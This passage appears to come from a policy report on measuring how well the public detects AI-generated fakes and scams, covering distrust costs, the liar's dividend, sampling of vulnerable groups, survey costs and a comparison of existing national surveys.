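Teaching to the test is harmful when a course trains people to spot the flaws of one AI generator. It is much less harmful when the test is a checking task, because the best preparation is learning to look up the sender or call back on a known number, which the government wants people to do anyway.

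### The cost of blanket distrust

The easiest way to raise a score for detecting fakes is to make people distrust everything. Whether that helps them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example of 1,000 videos, Mira, who was suspicious, caught five more fakes than Tom, who was trusting, but she also rejected 495 more genuine videos. She did better than Tom only if missing a fake is more than 99 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine video.

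That could easily be true of requests for money, but it is much less likely for news, because someone who rejects most genuine reports can no longer learn what is happening. A government should therefore not count a shift towards answering "fake" as progress in itself, and should report bias separately for scams and news.

Widespread distrust also helps liars, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly claim that AI made it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

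A survey could measure how well people distinguish honest denials from false ones by showing each respondent a genuine or fabricated recording and telling a random half that the speaker denies it is real. Suppose the denial lowers belief in a genuine recording from 70% to 50%, and belief in a fabricated one from 40% to 20%. Both drops are 20 points, so the denial works as well for a liar as for an honest person. In a more resilient public, the denial would lower belief in the fabricated recording much more than in the genuine one, especially if respondents could look for other evidence. Researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards and avoid using current candidates close to an election.

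Some people respond to online dangers by staying offline. DSIT states that concerns about online safety keep around one in seven adults offline. This seems too high, since most adults over 65 have internet access at home and younger people are even more likely to have it. The figure may describe a narrower group. Even a small number would matter for measurement, because an online survey would leave these people out and a test of how many online fakes people fall for would count them as perfectly safe.

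### Vulnerable groups and the budget

A national average can improve while the people most at risk fall further behind. According to Barratt, organisations that use Ofcom's research want more detail on people with low digital skills, migrant and minority communities, young people from poorer backgrounds and people with long-term health conditions. Several warned that recruiting more people from these groups isn't enough unless analysts also use the results.

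Sample size makes this difficult. A group that makes up a tenth of a 4,100-person sample has 410 members. With the same design effect, the survey could reliably detect a fall from 82% to 72% in that group, but not a much smaller fall. To detect a fall to 76%, it would need about 1,100 members of the group. Researchers can interview extra people from a few groups and give them less weight in the national average, or combine several waves, but they can't do this for every group of interest.

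Some people will also score low because of the test's format or language, not because they are easily deceived. A blind respondent can't judge a silent video, and someone answering in a second language may miss an odd phrase that a native speaker would notice. The survey should offer equivalent items in other forms and languages, and report results by medium. Publishing a ranking of groups by gullibility would be unwise because it could stigmatise them and help scammers choose targets. Results showing what support each group lacks would be more useful to the people who provide it.

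The main expense is interviewing. At an assumed £150 per interview, a wave of 4,100 interviews would cost about £615,000 and a wave of 15,900 about £2.4 million. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions up to £4 million in AISI seed grants for projects to safeguard societal systems. A government could reduce the cost by running the full survey every two years and adding a few repeated questions to an existing survey in between.

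### What existing surveys already do

No existing national survey meets all these requirements, but each of the main ones meets some.

| Requirement | Singapore's cybersecurity survey | Ofcom's practical tests | OECD's Truth Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample, including people offline | Unclear | No, online panels | No, mostly opt-in panels |
| Genuine and fake items | Yes | Not for the scam email | Yes |
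| Sensitivity and bias reported separately | No | No | No, but accuracy on true and false claims is available |
| Checking allowed | No | No | Only by opening more text |
| Field test | No | No | No |
| Loss data for the same population | Yes, from the police | Yes, from the Crime Survey and banks | No |
| Items and dates made public | Dates, but few details of the items | Yes | Dates and the AI model, but not which claims people saw |
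| Able to show a three-point change | No, too few people | Nearly | Only one round so far |

Ofcom may do better in the first row with its redesigned survey. The field test and the checking tasks would be the most expensive additions for all three organisations, but some gaps would cost little to close. Singapore's agency could publish how many videos people judged and report results for deepfakes and genuine videos separately. The OECD could publish its claims with the results for each claim in every country. Ofcom could add a genuine delivery email to its scam test.
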